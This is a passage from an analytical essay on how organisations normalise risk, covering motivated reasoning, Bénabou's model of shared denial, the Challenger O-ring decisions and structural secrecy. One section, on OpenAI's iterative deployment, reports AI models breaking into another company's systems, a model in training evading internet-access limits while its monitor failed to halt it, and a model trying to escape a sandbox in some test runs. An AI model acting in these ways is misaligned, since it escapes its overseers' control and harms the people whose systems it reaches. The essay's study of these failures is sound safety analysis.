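Both groups stood to earn money or course credit for accurate guesses, so rewarding accuracy did not remove the bias. Warning people about it did not remove it either. In earlier work by the same researchers, participants who learned about the bias expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune. Kunda offers a likely reason why listing weaknesses worked when rewards did not. Wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better way to think about the problem, and the list gave the students one.

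The instructions also told motorcyclists that judges often award less than they expect, and drivers that judges often award more, so some students may simply have adjusted their guesses. But the earlier warnings failed, which suggests that a hint alone would not have helped so much.

These stakes were small, and people had held them for less than an hour. An engineer's stake may be much larger and go back years, which ought to make the bias worse. But she also has a stronger reason to be right, because a pump that kills someone could make her shares worthless. The lawsuit experiment cannot show which effect matters more, because players lost very little by guessing wrongly about the judge.

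### Auditors who want to please a client

Auditors resemble a company's safety reviewers more than litigants do, because their job is to be impartial. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants the same information about a company for sale and assigned them to act for either the buyer or the seller, some of them as auditors. Those on the seller's side valued the company more highly than those on the buyer's side.

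To check whether the participants were just telling their clients what the clients wanted to hear, the researchers also asked for private valuations and paid for accuracy. The private valuations were biased in the same direction as the public ones, which suggests that the participants had come to believe what they told their clients. Paying for accuracy did not correct the bias here either, probably because the participants had already read the information with a client in mind.

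*More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in civil lawsuits, describes a similar pattern among working experts. Given the same facts, psychologists who thought the prosecution had hired them gave defendants higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The article also reports that law students randomly assigned to a side in a mock appeal came to think that both the evidence and the moral case strongly favoured that side.

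Disclosing a conflict of interest does not reliably help either. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal how they were paid than when they could keep it secret. The people they advised allowed for the conflict, but not enough. A safety reviewer at the pump company who admits that her bonus depends on the launch has therefore not corrected her judgement, and her colleagues will not know how much to discount it.

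### Bénabou's model of shared denial

In these experiments, each person's stake influences their own judgement. In a company, many people have a stake in the same project, and what happens to each of them depends on what the others do. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) built a mathematical model of how denial can spread in such a group, even if nobody pressures anyone and everyone has the same information.

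The model has three dates. News about the project arrives at date 0, people work and look forward to the result at date 1, and the result comes at date 2. In the notation below, the raised *i* labels a person and is not a power.

- **The players.** There are *n* people. At date 1 each person *i* either carries on with the project (eⁱ = 1), at a personal cost *c*, or holds back (eⁱ = 0).
- **The project's value.** This is θ. With probability *q* the news is good and θ = θH. With probability 1 − *q* it is bad and θ = θL, which is lower and may be negative. The gap θH − θL is written Δθ.
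- **Dependence on others.** At date 2, person *i* receives θ[αeⁱ + (1 − α)e⁻ⁱ], where e⁻ⁱ is the average choice of everyone else. The share α depends on the person's own choice and 1 − α on the choices of colleagues.
- **Anticipation.** While waiting, each person enjoys or dreads the result they expect. The strength of this feeling is *s*, so someone who expects to receive 10 gets *s* × 10 in pleasure beforehand. Future payoffs count for a fraction δ of present ones.
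- **Facing or denying bad news.** Everyone sees the same news. If it is bad, a person can face it, or deny it at a mental cost *m* and then remember it as good. The rate at which person *i* faces bad news is λⁱ, and the rate among colleagues is λ⁻ⁱ.

In Bénabou's model, someone who knows that she tends to deny bad news does not fully trust her memory of good news. The probability she assigns to that memory being true is r = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λⁱ)], where *q* is the prior probability of good news and λⁱ is the probability that she faces bad news when she receives it. If she always faces bad news, r is 1 and she can trust her memory completely. If she never does, r equals *q* and her memory gives her no new information.

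Bénabou also assumes that

θL < c/[(s + δ)α] < c/(δα) < qθH + (1 − q)θL.

Someone who knows the news about a project is bad will hold back, while someone with only her initial expectations to go on will continue. People who deny bad news therefore keep working on projects they should have dropped.

### When denial spreads

Suppose the news is bad. Subtracting what a person gets by facing it from what she gets by denying it gives her net gain from denial:

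−m − δ[c − (δ + s)αθL] + δsr[Δθ + (1 − α)λ⁻ⁱθL]

The term −m is the mental burden of denial. The first square bracket is the loss from continuing a bad project, and the rest of the formula is the value of hope.

In Bénabou's model, when bad news means that a project will do harm, an insider has more reason to deny the news if her colleagues deny it, and less if they face it. Colleagues in denial press on with the project, which will hurt her later. Accepting the truth then means facing that harm as well as the original bad news, so she has more to gain by not thinking about it. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

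If θL is positive, the effect is reversed. Suppose the pump is safe but will sell badly. The project is worth less than everyone hoped, but each colleague who keeps working on it out of misplaced optimism still brings in some money. This makes the truth easier to bear, so the engineer has less need to deny it. Bénabou regards this optimism as good morale because it can motivate effort that benefits everyone.

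Both outcomes can sustain themselves in the same group if the effect is strong enough. Setting λⁱ and λ⁻ⁱ to 1 in the formula shows that facing facts is a stable outcome when *s* is no higher than

s(1) = (m/δ + c − δαθL) / θH.

Setting them both to 0 shows that denial is a stable outcome when *s* is at least

s̄(0) = (m/δ + c − δαθL) / (αθL + qΔθ).

The two fractions have the same numerator, so the second is smaller whenever its denominator is larger. That simplifies to

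(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

The right-hand side is the harm each person suffers from colleagues' denial. When this harm exceeds the left-hand side, a group may settle into either realism or denial over a range of *s*.

### Five engineers and one bad pump

Suppose five engineers work on the pump and their choices count equally, so α = 0.2. A good pump is worth θH = 10, and a dangerous one is worth θL = −10 because of lawsuits and lost jobs. The chance of good news was 90%. Carrying on costs c = 0.5, the strength of anticipation is s = 0.2, and for simplicity δ = 1 and m = 0. These values satisfy Bénabou's assumption, since −10 < 2.08 < 2.5 < 8. All five engineers now see bad news from the overnight test.

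If the engineer's four colleagues face the news, they hold back. If she faces it too, she can hold back and end up with 0. If she denies it, she spends 0.5 on the work and loses 2 (0.2 × 10) from the damage she does herself. In the meantime she gains 2 (0.2 × 10) from hope, because someone who normally faces facts has no reason to doubt her memory that all is well. Her total is −0.5, so she does better by facing the news.

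If her colleagues deny the news, she will lose 8 from their work whatever she does. If she faces the news, she also dreads that loss, which takes away another 1.6 (0.2 × 8) and brings her total to −9.6. If she joins them in denial, the denial itself takes away 0.5 and her loss rises to 10. But she now thinks there is a 90% chance that the pump is good, so she expects to gain 8, and that hope adds 1.6. Her total is −8.9, so she does better by denying the news.

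| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −9.6 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −8.9 |

In both cases, she loses 2.5 through denial, in wasted work and extra damage. When her colleagues are realistic, denial gives her 2 of hope, which is less than she loses. When they are not, it replaces 1.6 of dread with 1.6 of hope, a gain of 3.2, which is more than she loses.

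The same five engineers, given the same news, could therefore all end up with 0 or all end up with −8.9. An investigator who found them in denial would be wrong to conclude that they were unusually weak or dishonest, because none of them could do better by changing course on their own.

The outcome depends on the figures chosen. If half of each engineer's payoff depended on her own choice instead of a fifth, *s* would have to be at least 0.42 for denial to last, so with *s* at 0.2 the team would face the news. A worse disaster can also end denial. With θL at −30, an engineer whose colleagues are all in denial does better by facing the news (−28.8) than by denying it (−29.3). Bénabou shows, however, that when people's payoffs depend heavily on each other's choices, worse news can instead push a realistic group into denial.

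Employees' finances are often closely tied to their company's success. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company shares. Many staff at AI labs also hold shares in their employer.

### Why subordinates follow their leaders

In a company with ranks, people do not affect one another equally. A junior engineer can lose her job because the chief executive ignored bad news, but if she works too hard on a doomed pump, it hardly affects the chief executive. Bénabou accounts for this by letting each person's choice affect every other person differently. How someone responds to bad news then depends most on how the people who can hurt her most respond to it.

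If one manager replaces four of the five engineers, and the manager's decision has the same total weight as theirs, 0.8, the figures in the table stay the same. The remaining engineer therefore faces the news if the manager faces it and denies it if the manager denies it. The engineer's attitude has little effect on the manager's. Bénabou proves that, for a range of values, whether a manager faces bad news, denies it or does some of each depends only on the manager's own susceptibility to hope and dread. Where the manager consistently faces facts or consistently denies them, the worker does the same.

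Denial can spread from managers to their staff without anyone giving an order or punishing anyone. Realism can spread too, since a realistic manager makes it easier for everyone below to be realistic. Managers' denial spreads further than their staff's, but the result does not imply that managers are more prone to it.

Denial also makes a group hostile to anyone who reminds it of the truth. Suppose the five engineers have denied the news and finished their work, and a sixth person reminds them of the test. In the model it is then too late to change anything, so the reminder only replaces 1.6 of hope with 2 of dread for each engineer, and all five would rather not hear it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra. Before any news arrived, the engineers would have wanted to protect such a person, because people who expect the truth to come out have less reason to deny it.

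Real engineers can usually still do something after the work is finished, such as recalling the pump. A late warning is therefore more useful in practice than in the model, though it may be just as unwelcome.

### What the model leaves out and what supports it

In Bénabou's model, people care about how they feel while they wait for an outcome, and they can, to some extent, ignore or forget what they have seen. He shows that the second assumption can be relaxed. In another version, people remember everything but can choose whether to learn the news, and they dislike learning it early. Ignorance then spreads when colleagues' ignorance adds to the risks a person bears. This version better describes a manager who arranges never to receive the test logs.

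A more serious limitation for safety is that θ measures what the project is worth to the people working on it, and the model doesn't include patients. If a faulty pump harmed patients but never cost the company anything, θL might be positive for the staff, and one engineer's denial would not encourage another's. The engineers might still launch the pump, but out of indifference or greed. If they care about patients, they also dread the harm to them, and θL turns negative again. Conscientious staff could then be more open to contagious denial than callous ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

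Reasonable evidence supports the model's account of individual psychology. Bénabou cites two experiments, by Eil and Rao (2011) and by Möbius and colleagues (2010), in which participants learned in stages how their IQ ranked against other people's. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when ranks were assigned at random instead of by IQ.

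The evidence on organisations is thinner. Cheng and colleagues (2012) studied the personal home purchases of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely than property lawyers, or financial analysts who followed other industries, to buy a home at the peak of the market, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. People who expected a crash would be unlikely to do this, so the study is good evidence that the managers believed in the boom. It cannot show that they picked up the belief from one another in the way Bénabou describes, because they may all have relied on the same optimistic forecasts.

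Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that there was no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. His model predicts that people will copy their colleagues' denial when the colleagues' mistakes are harmful, but will become more realistic as their colleagues become less so when the mistakes are beneficial. A general urge to conform would produce copying in both cases, so an experiment that varied only whether colleagues' mistakes hurt or helped could distinguish between these explanations.

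### Janis's groupthink

Bénabou took his title from a term that the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. Janis studied decisions by American governments, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives properly. He listed eight symptoms, among them an illusion of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, and members who appoint themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information.

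Janis thinks a group is held together mainly by its members' attachment to one another and their wish to stay united, whereas Bénabou's model ties them together through 1 − α, the extent to which each member's fate depends on the others. Five engineers who dislike each other but own shares in the same company could well fall into the groupthink Bénabou describes, but probably not the kind Janis does. Janis's theory also covers silence as well as false belief, because a member who censors himself may see the danger, whereas in Bénabou's model everybody in denial sincerely expects things to go well.

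Bénabou argues that pressure to conform cannot be the whole explanation, because people who only pretended to agree would act on their real opinions when nobody was watching, for example by selling their shares. Most of Enron's employees kept theirs, although they could have sold at nearly any point. This gives his argument some support, but many people never touch their pension investments, whatever they think of their employer.

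Experiments have given Janis's theory little support. Its central claim is that close-knit groups make worse decisions, particularly under a domineering leader. Matie Flowers tested this in 1977 with teams of students and found that teams made more proposals when their leaders invited discussion, but whether the teams were close-knit made no clear difference. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of close-knit teams censored themselves less than those in other teams, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Historians and psychologists have since disputed his accounts of the government decisions on which he built the theory.

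The results of these experiments count against the idea that friendship within a team is itself a danger. Janis's defenders can fairly reply that student teams meeting for an hour were never under the stress he had in mind, such as that of a cabinet at war. The results do little to weaken Bénabou's explanation, because the students had almost nothing to lose from one another's mistakes.

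## How repeated departures from the rules become normal

In Bénabou's model, bad news arrives once, and each engineer either faces it or denies it. Real bad news often arrives bit by bit, each piece only slightly worse than the last, and people can end up accepting all of it without denying any. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see repeated departures from a standard as acceptable because nothing has gone wrong.

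Suppose the pump company's rule is that a pump must never exceed its set dose. After the eleven-second double dose harms nobody, the team decides very brief overdoses are tolerable. When another pump overdoses for twenty seconds, the engineers ask whether twenty seconds is much worse than eleven, and no longer ask whether a pump should overdose at all.

People who have normalised a departure from the rules may sincerely believe that the product is safe, and they may follow every procedure, including the one for granting exceptions. This differs from ordinary rule-breaking, such as when an engineer knowingly skips a required test to get home early. It also differs from recklessness, such as when a manager ships a pump despite thinking it will probably kill someone.

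According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger seemed to describe one. She changed her mind when she read the original documents. She told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". In ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), she traces the fatal mistake to a belief in acceptable risk that developed among the people doing the work, pressure on them to keep production going, and habits of judgement they had learned as engineers. Her book adds structural secrecy, the way an organisation's structure keeps knowledge from the people who need it.

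### The shuttle's O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had let hot gas escape.

Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was supposed to hold the gas back, and the secondary ring was a backup. A layer of putty protected both from the heat. The Presidential Commission reports that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, so the original standard allowed no damage.

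Doubts about the joint began before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster casing with water at high pressure and found that the joint bent open, which could leave the spare ring loose. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close, and thought the effect was too small to matter. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one in 1978 and one in 1979, and the commission found no reply to either.

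The table below lists the main steps from the shuttle's first flight in April 1981 onward, based on the commission's account. The temperatures are those of the joints at launch.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (second flight, 70°F) | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
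| December 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall's managers that the spare ring might not work once the joint bent | They reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, and NASA waived its rule requiring one in March 1983 |
| February 1984 (flight 41-B, 57°F) | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | They accepted "some" erosion on the next flight |
| January 1985 (flight 51-C, 53°F) | Soot had passed the primary ring in two joints between segments, and heat had reached a spare ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
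| April 1985 (flight 51-B, 75°F) | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the spare had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights |

Each decision came with a technical argument. After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and laboratory tests suggested that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. That left a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared this with the worst loss so far in a joint between segments, 0.053 inches, and told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half.

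Then flight 51-B came back with 0.171 inches missing from a ring. Mulloy explained that the 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one had not. He and his colleagues blamed a leak test at too low a pressure, in which the putty could have hidden a faulty seal, and they raised the pressure for later flights. But the test contributed to the damage, because the air blew holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after NASA first raised the pressure, and to 88% after the second increase. Engineers at both organisations knew that higher pressure meant more holes, but they accepted this because they wanted to be certain that the rings were in place.

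By the end of 1985, Marshall was asking Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, even though a team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff had already entered the problem as closed. Challenger therefore flew with no record of a constraint or a waiver.

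### The night before the launch

Thiokol's engineers had begun to worry about cold after flight 51-C. In bench tests in 1985, they squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart, as a joint does when it opens. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. That July, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned a vice-president in writing that the joint could fail and kill people.

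On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that Challenger should not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers objected that NASA had no such rule and that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then recommended launching, over the engineers' objections. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm limit of 53°F became a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

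The air was 36°F when Challenger lifted off. The joint that failed was at 16°F, according to a Thiokol calculation that a U.S. House of Representatives committee published after the accident.

The engineers had a better argument than they managed to make that night. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers compared only the flights on which rings had suffered heat damage. Those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The undamaged flights supply the pattern:

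| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage in the joints between segments |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared the damage on cold flights with the damage on warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because one warm flight's boosters sank before anyone could inspect them and all four cold flights came after NASA raised the leak-test pressure. But even among the fifteen flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1%.

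### A mistake or misconduct

The commission and Vaughan disagree about how much the managers are to blame. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission decided that the managers at Thiokol and Marshall either knew the joints were hazardous or ought to have known. Vaughan thinks managers and engineers had together come to believe, over several years, that the joints were safe enough.

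The joint's classification supports Vaughan's account. Three years before the accident, managers signed a document stating that they could not rely on the backup ring, but several still believed it would work in all but the worst cases. People covering up a danger would probably not have put it in an official list. The managers had a good reason for confidence, because the shuttle kept returning safely, but they were also influenced by their wish to keep flying, which was a bad reason.

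Other facts fit her account less well. NASA's procedures required Marshall to tell higher-level managers about launch constraints, but Marshall did not. An 18-page analysis of flight 51-C mentioned the cold, but the one-page version that reached the top-level review did not. Not everyone came to accept the damage, either. Ray objected before the first flight and Boisjoly before the last. Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, told colleagues in late 1985 that the company should stop shipping motors. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Normalisation therefore better explains the four years in which the damage caused so little alarm than the last night, when several engineers saw the danger and said so.

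### Why 24 safe flights prove little

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth, and the previous 24 had all returned safely. If each flight had an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. An unbroken safety record was therefore more likely than not, even at a level of risk that no airline would accept.

| Risk of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
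|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% |

Twenty-four safe flights are strong evidence only against very high risks. If a manager initially thinks the risk per flight is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, then by Bayes' rule 24 safe flights should lower the probability she gives to 2% from 50% to about 39%. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 safe flights in a row. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1.5%.

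Counting safe returns also leaves out evidence of damage. Seven of the 24 flights came back with damage to the kind of joint that later failed, and each case was a sign that the seals did not work as designed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one turn concludes that the next is safer. He said NASA had lowered its standards "because we got away with it last time".

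Experiments suggest that people treat a near miss, in which only luck prevented a failure, as a success, when it ought to make them more careful. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported that people who learned of earlier near misses judged a similar situation to be less risky than people who had not heard about them. Those who knew of the near misses were also more willing to take the risky option.

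### Whether gradual change is harder to notice

Research on vision gives some support to the idea that people miss gradual change. Daniel Simons and colleagues found in 2000 that people looking at a picture could miss large changes in it if the changes happened slowly enough. But this doesn't explain the shuttle case well, because inspectors measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch and noticed it every time. The amount of damage that seemed remarkable changed.

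In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that Americans remarked on unusual temperatures less and less when those temperatures kept recurring. People seemed to judge what was normal from the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years. The posts suggested that extreme temperatures still made people as unhappy as before, even after they had stopped talking about them. If engineers behave similarly, they may report a recurring fault less often even though it remains just as dangerous.

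In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published the best-known experiments on gradual misconduct. Participants approved or rejected another person's estimates of the money in a jar, and they approved inflated estimates more often when the figures rose gradually than when they rose suddenly. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so these results need independent support.

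Independent studies of related questions disagree. David Welsh and colleagues found in 2015 that people cheated more when the temptation to cheat grew in small steps than when it came suddenly. But in four bribery experiments in 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. Both studies concern people's own dishonesty, whereas Gino and Bazerman tested whether people notice someone else's. There is decent evidence that people's sense of what is normal shifts with experience, but much weaker evidence that gradual steps are the usual route to wrongdoing.

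### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

Robinson mainly criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He expects the failures to get bigger as systems become more capable, and he blames a culture of extreme confidence in which staff rush from one launch to the next. He wants AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy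 airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Financial Express reports that Robinson calls such incidents "typical of the industry". OpenAI tightened its controls, but a model in training later got around limits on its internet access. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

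NASA's standard for the shuttle was no damage, and its managers had to find a new argument each time they relaxed it. A company that practises iterative deployment, by contrast, expects some failures from the start, so a failure need not depart from any standard. That may be more honest than NASA's approach, but it also means nobody has to explain why an unexpected result is acceptable.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* also reports that the company promised tighter security in its test environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. There is some evidence that OpenAI does hold models back. Five days before the essay appeared, it cancelled the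 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Robinson's essay is one person's account of a large company. He also acknowledges hiring a public relations firm, though he says the decision to speak was his own. But few people were better placed to compare what OpenAI published about its safety with what its staff did.

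### The case for learning from small failures

There is a serious argument for iterative deployment. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that nobody can foresee most of the dangers of a new technology, so a society that forbids any trial until it can rule out error also gives up the knowledge that would have made it safer. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued similarly for releasing successively more powerful AI systems so that the company and the public could adjust gradually. A lab that kept its systems private for five years and then released a very powerful one would meet all its unforeseen problems at once, when they could do the most harm.

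The industries Robinson admires also learned from failure. Aviation became safe partly because people investigated crashes and near misses and then changed aircraft, training and procedures.

This works only if small failures come before large ones and have similar causes, and if the company has time to fix each failure before the next system arrives. Robinson doubts that these conditions will hold. Suppose that with each new generation of models, better safeguards halve the number of failures but greater capability triples the harm from each. Expected harm then rises by half every generation and after five generations is 7.6 times its original level, even though the company can truthfully report that failures have become much rarer.

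People can learn from an error only if they survive it. According to Wallstreetcn, Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, as warning of a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, a good record on small failures does not justify risking a large one. If the risk is much further off, people can prepare for it by learning from today's failures while they do little harm. Most of the dispute over iterative deployment is about when a failure could become irreversible.

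### Telling normalisation from learning

To insiders, normalisation can look much like learning. After each flight, NASA's engineers inspected the boosters, looked for the cause of any damage and, in Vaughan's words, quoted by Columbia Magazine, tried to "fix it so it didn't happen again" before the next flight. OpenAI could describe its own work in the same way.

One difference is whether people set the limit before or after they see the result. Suppose a pump company decides before a test to stop work if any overdose lasts longer than five seconds. If one lasts eleven, the company has learned something. If it then raises the limit to fifteen, it needs a reason that would have convinced its engineers before the test. NASA raised its limit on O-ring erosion from zero to 0.090 inches only after the rings had started to burn.

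People can also keep relying on an analysis after one of its predictions fails. Engineers who understand a fault should be able to predict roughly how bad it will be next time. On flight 51-B, the seal in one joint eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, thought this should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the other joints. Mulloy's team found a special explanation for that joint and kept the analysis for the rest.

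After a repair that works, a fault should become rarer or milder, but damage to the shuttle's nozzle joints became more common each time NASA raised the test pressure. A rule meant to halt work should also sometimes halt it. NASA's launch constraint had become a formality after being waived six times in a row.

OpenAI's record is mixed by these standards. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Asianet Newsable reports that it also paused some of its training while it strengthened safeguards, so its staff can still say no. But when a monitor meant to prevent a repeat of a serious failure raised an alarm, the run continued for hours. One such lapse could be an honest error. It would look more like normalisation if the company later decided that a delay of two and a half hours was normal.

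Published failure rates can help outsiders to judge, but only if the company has also published a limit. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. A company that has already said it will not release a model with a rate above 1% has to stop or explain itself. Without such a limit, staff can easily come to judge the next model against the 1.5% figure, and 2% will then seem only slightly worse.

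## How an organisation's structure keeps knowledge apart

NASA's engineers examined the damaged O-rings after each flight, but in many organisations nobody has enough of the evidence to be alarmed. The structural secrecy that Vaughan describes can cause this without anyone meaning to hide anything. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a volume of NASA history, Vaughan thinks poor communication between layers of management made the normalisation of deviance worse.

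Much of the separation comes from specialisation. People who know one part of a product well often know little about the rest, and may not understand another team's results even when they receive them. Managers also have to summarise, because executives cannot read every test log, and doubts are easy to leave out of a summary. Rules on who may know what prevent some of the remaining information from being shared. A company may restrict patients' records to protect privacy, legal advice to protect itself in court, and designs to stop competitors copying them.

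### Three teams and one pump

Suppose three teams at the pump company each know one fact about the new model.

| Team | What it knows | Why it isn't worried |
|---|---|---|
| Software | After any break in power, the pump doubles the flow for eleven seconds | The patient has just missed some of the drug and needs to catch up |
| Battery | When someone unplugs the pump, the power dips too briefly to stop the motor | The patient misses none of the drug |
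| Training | Nurses may unplug and reconnect a pump several times while moving a patient | The pump has a battery |

Together, these facts mean that each time a nurse unplugs the pump, the software makes up for a gap that never happened and gives the patient eleven seconds' worth of extra drug. With a powerful heart drug, several of these bursts in quick succession could be dangerous.

If a cleaner knocked a plug loose, that would explain the overnight test too. But a software engineer who saw the log would recognise the catch-up feature and conclude that the pump was working as designed. Encouraging staff to speak up would not help, because nobody on the three teams has a worry to raise.

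More meetings would probably help less than expected. A company with twenty teams has 1,140 possible groups of three, and it cannot convene each one in case their combined knowledge reveals a problem. It would do better to ask one engineer to trace how a single event, such as a nurse unplugging the pump, affects every part of it.

### How doubt drops out of summaries

Suppose the engineer who tested the pumps writes that one of the forty briefly gave a double dose, and that she is about 80% sure a bad sensor caused it. Her manager reports one anomaly, traced to a sensor. The vice-president tells the board that the pumps passed. Each shortened the message in a reasonable way, but the board doesn't know there was about a one-in-five chance of another cause. Something similar happened to the warning about cold as it moved up through NASA before Challenger's last flight.

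Leaving uncertainty out of reports does more harm when a decision depends on several of them. If eight teams are each 95% sure that their part is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is about 66% (0.95⁸). A board that receives eight reports marked "safe" cannot work this out, because none of them includes the 95% figure.

### When people arrange not to know

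In *The Unknowers* (2019), Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, uses the term strategic ignorance for ways of creating or exploiting gaps in knowledge, especially to avoid liability. In an earlier article on Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, she argued that regulators, doctors and manufacturers competed to show how little they had known about the drug's risks.

A manager who arranges never to receive a pump's test logs is practising strategic ignorance. People in Bénabou's model avoid bad news because it would make them miserable while they wait for the outcome. The manager, by contrast, may be calm about the pump and only want to be able to tell a court that nobody informed him.

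A dispute at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows how hard such a motive can be to establish. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. The Washington Post reported that in 2021, a few weeks after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children. According to documents that whistleblowers gave Congress, Meta suggested that researchers describe their findings more vaguely and involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might protect their communications. The whistleblowers alleged that the lawyers also edited some studies and blocked others.

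Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in Meta's virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a superior told the researchers to delete the recording and the written record of the teenager's account.

Meta called the allegations nonsense and accused the whistleblowers of leaking documents selectively to create a false narrative. It denied ever banning research with young people, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. On the German interview, it pointed out that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

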